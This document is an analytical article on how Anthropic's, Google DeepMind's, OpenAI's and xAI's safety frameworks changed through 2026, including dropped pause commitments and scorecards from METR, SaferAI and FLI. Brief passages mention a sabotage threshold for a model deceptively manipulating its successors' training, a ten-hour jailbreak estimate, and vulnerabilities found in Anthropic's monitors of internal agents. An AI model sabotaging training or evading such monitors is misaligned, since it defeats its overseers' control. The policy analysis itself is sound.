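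Anthropic's own plans are close to its recommendations for the industry on the dangers it already handles. If a model can help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, the company will keep its ASL-3 protections, and it expects to meet the industry standard too. The gap is much wider for novel weapons, which could do far more damage than COVID-19 did. Anthropic recommends that developers be able to resist well-resourced attackers, which would probably take about level 4 on RAND's security scale. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model and to advise policymakers on the most worrying threats.

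Anthropic also merged its AI research thresholds. It dropped the lower one, for a model that could replace a junior researcher, and kept a version of the upper one, for a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year. The new definition is vaguer because it no longer gives a figure in effective compute, although effective compute was hard to measure.

The required response at this threshold changed more than its definition did. Under version 2.2, a model that reached the threshold needed at least ASL-4 security. Now Anthropic promises to complete "moonshot" research projects on security, keep full logs of its critical development work, assess its models' alignment and improve its red-teaming. The security clause is weaker because a company can complete a research project on security without becoming secure.

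According to one review, version 3.0 restored protection against insiders, but here too the industry column differs from Anthropic's own plan. The industry column has the stricter measures, with controls on everyone up to the chief executive. At the research threshold, Anthropic itself plans to have AI search its logs for suspicious behaviour by staff and models.

The new sabotage threshold applies to a model that people rely on heavily and that has enough access, independence and capacity for deception to do lasting damage, for example by manipulating how its successors are trained. Anthropic will describe such a model's abilities and tendencies, Anthropic's own monitoring and the overall level of risk. The written case on misaligned goals in version 2.2 had to conclude that the risks were acceptable, whereas the new description can reach any conclusion.

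### Risk Reports, the Roadmap and external review

A Risk Report covers every model that Anthropic offers publicly, as well as internal models that pose significant extra risks, including any it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic must assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. If it goes ahead partly because competitors' models are dangerous anyway, it must also compare itself with those competitors and describe what it did to encourage regulation. When that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

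The new clause sets a firmer schedule than the old one, with a report every three to six months. Stein-Perlman had found in 2024 that the word "routinely" set no such limit. But Anthropic no longer promises that a worrying result will lead to a stricter set of safeguards.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap contains goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls them "ambitious, yet achievable" and says they are not hard commitments. It will report whether it meets them and "strive to avoid" lowering goals simply because it can't reach them.

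External review is required only if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one at the AI research threshold, and Anthropic has redacted so much that outsiders can't judge the conclusions. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish criticism as long as they protect confidential information. Their review is likely to come late, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the report and send it to the board first. The reviewers receive it within a week of that and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the review finished before the board sees the report.

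Anthropic's changelog is little help with any of this, because its entry for the largest rewrite in the policy's history is just two sentences and a link to the announcement. The announcement explains the main ideas but leaves out several smaller changes. For example, Anthropic used to promise to notify the US government when a model needed more than ASL-2 protection, and to run exercises for incidents that included a pause in training. Version 3.0 contains neither promise, and Williams and Freund don't list them either. On the other hand, regular staff now receive complete Risk Reports instead of summaries with the most sensitive information removed.

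### GovAI's six concerns

Williams and Freund identified six main changes: the pause commitment, the tiers, the split between promises and recommendations, future security, the AI research threshold and the risk categories. They noted that Anthropic gave no reason for removing nuclear and radiological weapons and cyber operations, and guessed that it now thought them unlikely to cause a catastrophe. However, the separate framework that Anthropic wrote for California's SB 53 does include cyberattacks.

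At first the two were most concerned that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause. A company that breaks such a promise by releasing a poorly protected model can expect public scrutiny and perhaps new regulation. Without the promise, they thought, Anthropic was more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. An actual pause would also have been a credible warning that might have moved others to act. They did not expect a Risk Report to have that effect, even if Anthropic said in it that the risk was unacceptable. Their concern was tempered because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and because the marginal-risk clause of 2024 had already made the promise conditional.

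Williams and Freund also worried that the many people who had believed the pause promise was binding, a belief Anthropic had not corrected, might now doubt the new promises as well. They understood this reaction but largely accepted the company's reasons. They were also concerned that some of the eleven companies with similar frameworks would follow Anthropic in weakening their promises but not in publishing more.

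The other three concerns were about what Anthropic could have done differently. If it is impractical for any company to be careful alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation, and they thought it was doing less than its own argument implied it should. It could have made more unconditional promises while giving up fairly little, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain level. Anthropic also still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

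On that last point, Anthropic says there are no well-established organisations for this kind of review. The company had taken a similar position on audits in 2024. Williams and Freund thought that, even if this is true, a promise to work with reviewers would show them there was demand and help such organisations develop.

### Why GovAI's reviewers became more positive

Williams and Freund's main argument for the change was that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company won't keep. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise and use the marginal-risk clause to get out of it, which would tempt the company to claim that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. The third option, which they preferred, was to drop the promise, explain why and do something else instead.

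The temptation remains under version 3.0 because Anthropic can still justify a release by comparing itself with its competitors. It must now publish the comparison, which should help, and if the comparison matters a great deal, the board and the Trust must approve it. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer write the case, and the board has to rely on what Anthropic knows about other companies' models to judge how dangerous they are.

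Williams and Freund valued the Risk Reports mainly because they cover internal models, which can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses them, and because Anthropic has to explain why it is going ahead. They wrote that no other leading company did this in a structured way. They liked the Roadmap because its goals are concrete, whereas Anthropic had never properly defined ASL-4 or explained how it would reach that level. They also thought frameworks must keep changing as models improve, and approved of Anthropic's willingness to rethink its own.

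On 17 March, Williams and Freund updated their post to include Anthropic's promise to match competitors' safeguards. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, and could introduce it at a comparable cost, it will make a "significant effort" to match it. Williams and Freund hoped that other companies would copy this promise and start a race to the top. The promise is a useful addition, though Anthropic says in the same passage that it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

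Their more positive view depends largely on treating the reports and the Roadmap as compensation for the lost promise. But Anthropic could have published both and still kept the promise, unless the documents and the promise were incompatible. Karnofsky argued that they partly were. Without some such argument, the new documents are a reason to welcome parts of version 3.0 but not to accept the loss of the pause. Williams and Freund gave no final verdict, concluding that whether the update does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies respond.

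### Existing safeguards and future ones

Williams and Freund also wrote that Anthropic "is not lowering any of its existing mitigations". They meant that under version 3.0 the company would keep the ASL-3 protections it had introduced in May 2025 and weaken only its promise to add stronger ones later.

That seems right as a description of what Anthropic was doing, but the text of version 3.0 guarantees a little less than version 2.2 did. Version 2.2 contained a full ASL-3 standard, which listed the attackers Anthropic had to withstand and the evidence it needed. In version 3.0, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" its protections and mentions several kinds, but adds that "specifics may change". The minimum for its classifiers, which screen questions and answers for dangerous content, is fairly clear, since they must be at least as robust as the first ones Anthropic used. For security,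 the policy refers only to "a number of noteworthy security controls". The old standard also applied to nuclear and radiological weapons, and version 3.0 makes no promise about them. Even so, Anthropic may well have kept all these protections in place.

No existing safeguard has changed, but the future safeguards matter more, because models were approaching the thresholds where they would apply. Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance of reaching, within two years, abilities that would probably have crossed the old ASL-4 thresholds. Anthropic weakened its commitments about models it doesn't yet have, and the purpose of a framework is to settle those commitments in advance.

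### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky published his own account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on the day of the release. He had worked with METR on the original idea of such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for this revision a month later. He took "significant responsibility" for the revision and stressed that he was not writing on the company's behalf.

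He had hoped in 2023 that the policies would make companies work urgently on safeguards, let them try out practices that governments could later require, and build agreement about the risks. Getting companies to pause voluntarily was not a core goal. METR's first post on the subject suggested that a company might continue if others were going ahead dangerously, but it would first have to exhaust other ways of stopping them, then tell its staff, board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic's 2024 clause was easier to invoke than the exception METR described.

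Karnofsky thought the old policy worked best where its goal was difficult but achievable. Many departments worked together to make models resistant to jailbreaks under the ASL-3 deployment standard, and he doubted this would have happened otherwise. A commenter on his post disputed how much this had achieved. The commenter, who acknowledged having thought about jailbreak resistance for only about five hours, estimated that someone could jailbreak essentially any model with about ten hours' effort, a minor obstacle for anyone seriously trying to build a weapon.

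He was less satisfied with the security standard, partly because Anthropic's staff disagreed about what it meant. Some thought the company was trying to stop even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard didn't cover such employees. This disagreement supports Greenblatt's suspicion that the footnote of May 2025 was more than an editorial change, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had been in breach before the change.

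Karnofsky saw the standards above ASL-3 as the main problem. People generally understood them to require protection against states, and he saw no plausible way to provide that soon without pausing, potentially for years, or slowing down so much that it amounted to a pause. RAND's report describes its highest security level as "currently not possible". Staff faced goals so far out of reach that they no longer knew what to work on. He compared this to running a 5K, where aiming for a personal best makes him faster than aiming for a world record.

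He also said that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant abilities, because the company would have to pause or slow down if it declared that a model had crossed an upper threshold. He didn't think the pressure had led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions. This account of the pressure is probably his most important evidence, because few outsiders could have supplied it. It is also uncomfortable for the company, because people under that pressure had earlier found its models to be below the thresholds.

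Removing the consequences should reduce the pressure but won't end it, because Anthropic still decides whether a model is "highly capable", and that finding can trigger compulsory outside review and, in some situations, a delay. One could also object that people who run a test will always be tempted to avoid a result that triggers a burdensome response, and that the decision could be given to someone else instead. Karnofsky favoured outside review but thought it too untried to require yet. He argued that an unreasonable reviewer could do a lot of harm because Anthropic would find it hard to answer in public without revealing secrets. He conceded that the threshold for requiring review should ideally be lower and said that a review of the first Risk Report was already under way.

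### Would a pause have worked as a warning?

Anthropic originally assumed that it would be clear when a model crossed a threshold. The company would then apply its safeguards and use the evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act. In its announcement, Anthropic admitted that this had mostly not happened. Its models passed most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported also produced ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study is finished.

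Karnofsky called this the "grey zone" and expected it to last a long time. He thought that if Anthropic paused while in the grey zone, it would look "deluded and over-alarmist", and its competitors would find it easier to raise money and hire people. Williams and Freund thought a pause could have been a credible signal. Neither side has much evidence, because no leading company had paused on these grounds. Karnofsky's argument is plausible for a pause based on uncertain tests, but weaker for one based on evidence the company could show to others. He accepted that a unilateral pause might be right in some circumstances and had described them in a private document, but he didn't trust himself to define them well enough for a commitment.

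The two accounts from inside Anthropic differ on the cause of the rewrite. The company blamed ambiguous evidence, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements it could hardly meet alone. Karnofsky wrote that the political situation was not new and that the revision mainly corrected design flaws. He acknowledged the difference in a footnote and considered both accounts honest.

Anthropic said it had rejected another option, which was to define ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, because it thought this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Outside readers would have had trouble detecting this weakening, because there was no earlier definition of ASL-4 for comparison. Anthropic deserves some credit for making a change that people could see.

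### How binding was the old promise?

The commenter who replied to Karnofsky accepted much of this reasoning but was angry for a different reason. The commenter wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that outsiders should hold it to the thresholds. The commenter had argued for years that no AI company could protect itself against state hackers and that Anthropic would eventually change the requirement, but employees had dismissed this. The commenter therefore saw the rewrite as "a meaningful breaking of a promise", even though the policy had always allowed for revisions.

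Karnofsky agreed that people could easily get the impression of a firm commitment to pause, and wrote that "Anthropic is responsible for that". But he pointed to the policy's escape clauses and the company's standing right to revise it. In the discussion, he said he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what. Hubinger, whose earlier comments the critic had quoted, objected that he had only been answering a claim that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. He maintained that the policy had been clear and that the company was now changing it.

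Private conversations are hard to check, but Anthropic's public statements mostly support the critic. In 2023, *Anthropic’s Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a forum post from inside the company, announced that Anthropic "has formally committed" to the policy. Version 2.2 opens by describing a "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and the marginal-risk clause is in a footnote twelve pages later. Even in version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that its previous policy had applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", though the footnote shows that this was not completely accurate.

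The footnote gives Williams and Freund some basis for saying that all the old commitments were "conditional in principle", but its position and wording limit that support. Anthropic attached the footnote to the rule for changing the policy, and it covered only the case of a dangerous competitor without equivalent safeguards. Until that case arose, the ordinary requirements applied.

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which careful developers stop and careless ones carry on, had "not yet arisen". Karnofsky had considered keeping the old policy until the company needed the exception in its promise, and said that this would not obviously have been wrong. He decided against it because staff would have had two conflicting plans to follow, and because he expected that using the exception would alarm nobody and would teach other companies that such promises don't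 last. Anthropic therefore replaced the promise without using the exception.

The replacement, an appendix on competitors, describes when Anthropic will still delay a model. The table applies both versions to a case where the company has a model above one of the upper thresholds and can't show that it is safe enough.

| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly has the only "highly capable" model | Holds back | Delays for as long as it has a significant lead |
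| All competitors with such models clearly have strong safeguards | Holds back | Delays until it matches them |
| A competitor poses a serious risk without equivalent safeguards | May lower its safeguards, if it acknowledges the overall risk and lobbies for regulation | May go ahead and explains why in a Risk Report |
| Anthropic can't tell how advanced or how safe its competitors are | Holds back | May go ahead |
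| The model could help create novel weapons but isn't "highly capable" at AI research, and no competitor is close | Holds back | May go ahead with ASL-3 protections |

Anthropic did make an existing condition more explicit for the case of a reckless competitor, but it gave up a promise in the last two cases. The case in which Anthropic can't tell is likely to be common, because the company expects that it often "will not have enough information" to know which situation it is in. Karnofsky also wrote that it is very hard to know what safeguards competitors have, or even what their unreleased models can do. He saw the appendix mainly as a statement of intentions and thought its benefits and drawbacks were both small.

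Williams and Freund noted this reversal but gave it little emphasis. They wrote that Anthropic used to start from a high level of safeguards and lower it if competitors did less, and now starts from a lower level and raises it if competitors do more or if Anthropic has a clear lead. This describes the change better than their statement that the old promise was conditional anyway. Both versions contain conditions, but uncertainty now favours going ahead, whereas it used to favour holding back.

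One qualification in Anthropic's favour is that version 2.2 had detailed rules for pausing only where a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready. For the higher thresholds, a pause followed from the general promise and from a duty to specify the safeguards before training or deploying such a model. ASL-3 was in place by 2026, so the part of the pause commitment that could still affect the company was the part it had explained least. Anthropic could hardly have argued that ASL-4 required nothing, though it might have disputed at length what the standard did require.

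The power to amend the policy is a poorer defence. One critic argued that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Karnofsky answered that the revision had taken a year of hard work, and that people should ask whether a change is good instead of assuming that any loosening is dishonourable. He is right that a company should be able to correct a bad promise. But every framework can be amended, and if that made its promises conditional, no change could ever count as weakening them. The old clause ruled out releases that the new one allows, so the new clause is weaker even if Karnofsky is right that the change was an improvement.

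Williams and Freund pointed out in a footnote that, with the old language gone, it was unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it couldn't meet even the promises it still makes unconditionally. Five weeks later, in version 3.1, Anthropic added a statement that it may pause in other cases too.

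## Repeated scorecards and surveys: METR, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute

The Midas Project chooses which cases to log, so readers can't tell what it left out. An organisation can avoid this problem by asking the same questions about every company on one date and repeating the exercise later. METR lists the elements the frameworks share, SaferAI scores them against a long list of criteria, and a panel of experts grades the companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). A difference between two editions can mean that a company changed its policy, but also that the scorers changed their questions or judged the same policy differently.

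### METR's common elements

METR published the first edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* in August 2024, covering Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It revised that edition in November, expanded the survey to twelve companies in March 2025 and updated it again in December 2025. For each of nine elements, METR lists the companies whose frameworks contain it. The table compares the March and December 2025 editions.

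| Element | March 2025 | December 2025 | Change in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 9 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | 11 | None |
| Safeguards for deployment | 11 | 12 | Cohere joined |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 | xAI joined |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 | NVIDIA joined |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | 7 | None |
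| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | 9 | Meta joined, xAI left |
| Accountability | 10 | 12 | xAI and NVIDIA joined |
| Rules for updating the policy | 12 | 12 | None |

None of the counts fell, although two of the companies had loosened relevant clauses. Between the two editions, OpenAI dropped its rule about testing whenever effective compute doubled. OpenAI stayed on the list for test timing, presumably because its second framework still specifies when to test. Google DeepMind deleted its explicit sentence about pausing, but METR still lists the company under conditions for halting development, so the table doesn't show the deletion.

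METR records only whether an element is present because it set out to describe what the frameworks share. In March 2025, it wanted to know whether nine newer frameworks included the elements it had found in the first three, which required only a yes or no for each element. METR also warned that some of the policies differ substantially.

A survey of this kind can still show when a company adds or removes a whole topic. METR also lists the dangers each framework covers, and comparing the two editions shows that OpenAI dropped persuasion and Google DeepMind added manipulation. Cyber operations appear as a new entry for Anthropic, but Anthropic had promised since October 2024 to investigate them and still had no threshold for them in December 2025. METR seems to have changed how it classified that promise, which looks the same in the table as a change of policy.

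METR doesn't appear to have published its own comparison of successive versions, but it makes comparisons easier for others by collecting the policies on a web page, *Published company policies*, in the hope of enabling "dialogue, comparison, and critique". Its more critical work has moved from the policies to the evidence behind them. In 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and the section on automated research in the company's February Risk Report. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities that comparing two versions of a policy could not have revealed.

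### SaferAI's 65 criteria

SaferAI assessed the same twelve companies in far more detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, first published in December 2025 and later revised) uses 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. Risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, and risk treatment are close to the three dimensions of SaferAI's 2024 ratings. The fourth group, risk governance, covers who makes decisions, who challenges them and what the company discloses.

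Each criterion has a checklist. The risk tolerance checklist requires a company to state the maximum risk it will accept in each area, though it can describe a scenario instead of giving a number. The scorers then give a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A company gets 0% if it doesn't mention the subject and 50% if it has a structured approach with important gaps. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

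One researcher scored the first three groups of criteria and another scored governance. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency between companies. For every score, the researchers published the passages they relied on, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement. Readers who disagree with a score can therefore check the passages behind it, which is much harder with a letter grade.

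The totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI got 33% and Google DeepMind 20%. Anthropic and OpenAI had similar totals but different strengths, with Anthropic leading on treatment and governance and OpenAI on identification and analysis.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" by taking the highest score that any company had achieved on each criterion and combining these scores using the same weights. The result was 54%, so a company could score three times the median by copying promises that other companies had already made.

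The ceiling is good evidence against a company's claim that stronger promises are impractical, but it doesn't prove that one company could keep them all. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five leading developers. The researchers noted that such companies may find it easier to write ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. One of them, G42 in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% for promising annual external audits. The researchers disclosed in the study that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework.

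The study also shows that a tick in METR's table can mean little. METR found accountability measures at all twelve companies, but Stelling and colleagues gave those companies governance scores of between 7% and 49%. Seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audits.

Some revisions also don't affect SaferAI's scores. The researchers checked whether a company promised to do something, not whether it would do it well. A company gets credit for defining a threshold even if the threshold is too high. OpenAI raised its Critical threshold for AI research in 2025, but a scorer using these criteria might reasonably have given both versions the same mark. A change to one criterion's score also has little effect on the total. If all 65 criteria counted equally, a drop from 75% to 25% on one criterion would lower a company's total by less than one percentage point.

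The individual scores are more useful for comparing versions. Anthropic got 90% for sharing information with governments and other companies, partly because it had promised to notify the US government. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which came out too late for the study. Anyone who rescored the policy would have to reconsider the 90% and would notice the change.

### Two revisions, criterion by criterion

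xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while SaferAI was assessing them. Stelling and colleagues therefore compared the old and new texts and named the criteria on which each company lost marks, though they didn't say how many marks it lost.

xAI's draft of February 2025 promised to have outside experts test its safeguards. In the August version, the company promised only that it "may" give outside experts unredacted copies of its publications. It had also said that it would notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, and this too became something it "may" do. The researchers found that these changes lowered xAI's scores for outside verification, audits, escalation and information sharing.

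Other readers saw the same revision differently. The Midas Project considered the August text fuller than the draft. After the revision, METR added xAI to its lists for accountability and for conditions on halting deployment, but removed it from the list for test timing. These findings are compatible, since xAI filled gaps in some places and weakened its wording in others, so a single label for the whole revision would be misleading.

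SaferAI compared versions 2 and 3 of Google DeepMind's framework, which few others had done. Some of its findings concern clauses already discussed, such as the vaguer thresholds, the use of rivals' models in release decisions and the missing names of the internal councils. It also found two changes to what happens after a release. Version 2 listed what the company would monitor, including incidents of misuse and the results of continued testing, while version 3 refers only to "post-market monitoring". The company also changed its statement that it "will" update its safety cases to say that it "may" do so if monitoring makes this necessary. Both changes weaken the framework, which matters because a safeguard that works on release day can fail once people find a way around it.

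The comparison is less reliable on the provision about rivals. Stelling and colleagues wrote that version 2 had no similar provision, which is true for release decisions but leaves out the "may depend" sentence that had alarmed the LessWrong commenter. The comparison also lists only changes that lowered a score and omits the wider rule on safety cases, so it can't show whether the framework became weaker overall.

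The researchers accepted that a company may have good reasons to revise a promise, or may keep a practice it no longer describes in public. They objected mainly that neither company had explained its changes, and contrasted this with the detailed reasons Anthropic gave for giving up its unilateral pause.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute grades companies on much more than their frameworks. The fourth edition of its index, published in July 2026, covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas, from safety tests to military work. The institute gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. It then gave the evidence to a panel of seven experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger and the governance researcher Robert Trager.

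Each panellist gave grades from A to F in the areas they knew best. The Future of Life Institute set no weights for the indicators within an area, so each panellist decided how much each one counted. The institute averaged the panellists' grades for each area, then averaged the six areas to get an overall score. It keeps the individual grades confidential.

Anthropic got a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. (One sentence in the results section gives OpenAI a C+, but its score of 2.28 is just below 2.3, the value of a C+.) The other six companies got a D+ or lower. The table compares the top three companies' results with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025).

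| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | B to C+ | B to C+ | C+ to C+ |
| Current harms | C+ to B- | C- to C | C to C |
| Safety frameworks | C+ to B- | C+ to C+ | C+ to C |
| Existential safety | D to D+ | D to D+ | D to D |
| Governance and accountability | B- to B | C+ to C | C- to C- |
| Information sharing | A- to B+ | B to B- | C to B- |
| Overall score | 2.67 to 2.66 | 2.31 to 2.28 | 2.08 to 2.01 |

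Anthropic's score hardly changed, although four of its six grades rose and two fell. Its grade for safety frameworks rose after it withdrew its best-known promise. Google DeepMind's grade for safety frameworks fell after it released version 3.1, which the reviewer from GovAI's team had called a "meaningful improvement". A reader judging the latest revisions by these grades would conclude that Anthropic had strengthened its framework and Google DeepMind had weakened its own.

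The panel probably had reasons for the higher grade. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's framework was judged the most detailed, and mentions its outside reviews of Risk Reports, which were new in version 3.0. But the panellists may also have compared Anthropic with other companies more than with its own past, even though the institute gave them absolute standards. The individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't check whether they did.

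The letter grades can also mislead. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C because its score dropped by 0.03, while Google DeepMind's score dropped by 0.07 and its grade stayed the same. The Future of Life Institute had raised OpenAI's score by 0.21, from 2.10 in July 2025 to 2.31 in December, although the company issued no new version of its framework in between. Anthropic scored 2.64 that July and has stayed within 0.03 of that since, even though it rewrote its entire policy.

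The institute took this index's four indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and used some of SaferAI's evidence, though its own panel did the grading. If SaferAI and the panel both give a company low marks for the same missing clause, their findings are not fully independent.

### Four weakened pause commitments

The institute's written findings are more informative about revisions than its grades are. The institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally" if their models approached certain danger levels. It recommended that Anthropic reverse the change it made in version 3.0 and that Google DeepMind restore its earlier pause commitments.

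The four cases are less alike than they appear in the summary. Anthropic's is the clearest because the company replaced a general promise with one that depends on its competitors. Google DeepMind weakened its pause clause in version 2 and deleted it in version 3. This supports the finding, although Stein-Perlman had not considered the first version a commitment.

For OpenAI, the panellists cited the marginal-risk clause of April 2025 as evidence. "Weakened" is fair, because the clause gives the company a way to use weaker safeguards. But OpenAI kept its promise to halt development at the Critical level, whereas Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause. In its discussion of the frameworks, the institute says only that Meta "backslided" and does not compare the old and new wording.

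The changes also happened at different times. OpenAI made its change in April 2025 and Google DeepMind made its changes in February and September 2025, all before the previous edition of the index. The finding covers how the companies' promises have changed since their first frameworks, so it doesn't mean that four companies loosened them in the first half of 2026.

METR's December 2025 list of companies with conditions for halting development included all four, and was one company longer than in March. This is consistent with the finding of the institute's panel, because METR counted companies that still had some such condition, while the panel asked whether the conditions were as strong as before. But someone who read only METR's survey could think that pause commitments were spreading, when the leading developers were making theirs easier to avoid.

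The strongest criticism became broader as it was repeated. In its detailed discussion, the Future of Life Institute attributes to one reviewer the view that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Its summary attributes this view to "reviewers" and extends it to all four companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* then attributes it to the panel.

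Axios also noted that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risks and that several panellists share its concerns. Russell, for example, was quoted by the Future of Life Institute accusing companies of planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". This accusation is more accurate for Anthropic, which can now proceed and explain why in a Risk Report, than for Google DeepMind, which still requires an approved safety case. The panel's outlook is a reason to check its claims against the frameworks, which mostly support what it says about pause commitments.

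### A level total and a changed rubric

Total scores are a poor guide to how a framework has changed. Suppose an analyst scores a framework on four equally weighted criteria, and the company then weakens its pause commitment and improves its public reporting. The two changes could cancel out, leaving the total the same.

| Criterion | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Pause commitment | 75% | 25% |
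| Public reporting | 25% | 75% |
| Security | 50% | 50% |
| Capability thresholds | 50% | 50% |
| Total | 50% | 50% |

The total stays at 50%, although the company has made two large changes. The analyst has in effect decided that better reporting makes up for a weaker pause commitment. That opinion may be reasonable, but most readers won't realise that the total reflects it.

Suppose the company changes nothing the following year, but the analyst counts public reporting double. The total becomes (25 + 2 × 75 + 50 + 50) ÷ 5, or 55%, and the company seems to have improved. If the analyst doubles the weight of the pause commitment instead, the total becomes (2 × 25 + 75 + 50 + 50) ÷ 5, or 45%, and the same text seems to have got worse. To separate the effect of changes in the text from the effect of changes in the weights, the analyst would have to score the old text again with the new weights.

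SaferAI's ratings have this problem. Anthropic's last grade on the 2024 scale, 1.9 out of 5, is equivalent to 38%, and its later score was 34%. The four-point drop is not reliable evidence about Anthropic's policy, because SaferAI had changed its criteria and stopped counting model reports and published research, which Anthropic produces in large quantities. Stelling and colleagues gave good reasons for excluding these documents. Frameworks are lasting commitments, whereas a research paper may describe something a company did once, and counting every document favours companies that publish a lot. They also wrote that they keep their method fixed, which should make future scores easier to compare with those from this round.

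The Future of Life Institute has changed its questions less. For July 2026 it added two indicators on current harms, one on serious incidents and one on military use, and Trager joined the panel. Since the panellists choose their own weights, the grading standard can also change without any announcement.

A bigger change of this kind affected the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and other universities measure how much companies disclose about their models. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reported in its headline that transparency had plummeted from 58 to 40 points in a year. Further down, the article explained that the 2025 edition had new indicators and included several companies for the first time. One of them, xAI, scored 14, which would have lowered the average even if every other company had disclosed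 as much as before.

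## April to December 2026: revisions after Anthropic's third policy

Anthropic revised its policy four more times between April and July 2026, and version 3.4 was still the latest in mid-November. OpenAI announced in August that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework, but no third version seems to have appeared by early December.

Anthropic's four small revisions attracted far less attention than the February rewrite. Williams and Freund's comparison covers version 3.0, and we found no published comparison of a later version with its predecessor. The direction labels in the table therefore come from our own side-by-side reading of Anthropic's texts.

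| Version | Change | Anthropic's description | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | AI research threshold refers to the pace of AI progress, not researchers' productivity | Clarification, with "some substantive changes" | Clearer on what must double, vaguer on the baseline |
| 3.1 | Anthropic may pause in other cases too | Clarification | No different |
| 3.2 | The Trust can demand an external review and must approve the reviewers | New powers | Stronger |
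| 3.3 | New definition of the novel weapons threshold | Tracks the threat better | Mixed |
| 3.3 | Fewer updates on individual models | Refinement | Weaker |
| 3.4 | AI research threshold also requires double the fastest earlier pace | Tracks the threat better | Weaker |
| 3.4 | At least 200 staff, instead of all regular-clearance staff, get unredacted Risk Reports | Revised requirement | Weaker |
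| 3.4 | Risk Reports may leave out the last 30 days | Avoids rushed analysis | Weaker |
| 3.4 | Anthropic must disclose each redaction | New requirement | Stronger |
| 3.4 | Each external reviewer may see only part of a report | Clarification | Weaker |

### Version 3.1: what has to double

In version 3.0, the AI research threshold was the ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic says on its website that readers had noticed this could mean doubling either the pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic had meant the pace. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) gives the example of a year in which computation and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold, for a combined gain of 9x. A year at double that pace would bring a gain of 9 × 9, or 81x.

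The same model can cross the threshold on one reading but not the other. If AI tools let every researcher do twice as much but computing power stays scarce, overall progress might speed up by only 50%. That would be enough on the productivity reading but not under version 3.1. Anthropic was entitled to say what it had meant, but it chose the reading that is harder to meet.

The baseline also changed, which the website doesn't mention. It had been the pace of progress in 2018–2024, which outsiders can estimate from past models. In version 3.1, Anthropic instead uses the pace it would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions", which nobody can observe. A model could now reach the threshold sooner if ordinary progress slows down, or later if it speeds up. Anthropic wrote on its website that neither of the two updates significantly changed the substance. It wrote much the same in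 the changelog, but added, more accurately, that the threshold edit "involves some substantive changes".

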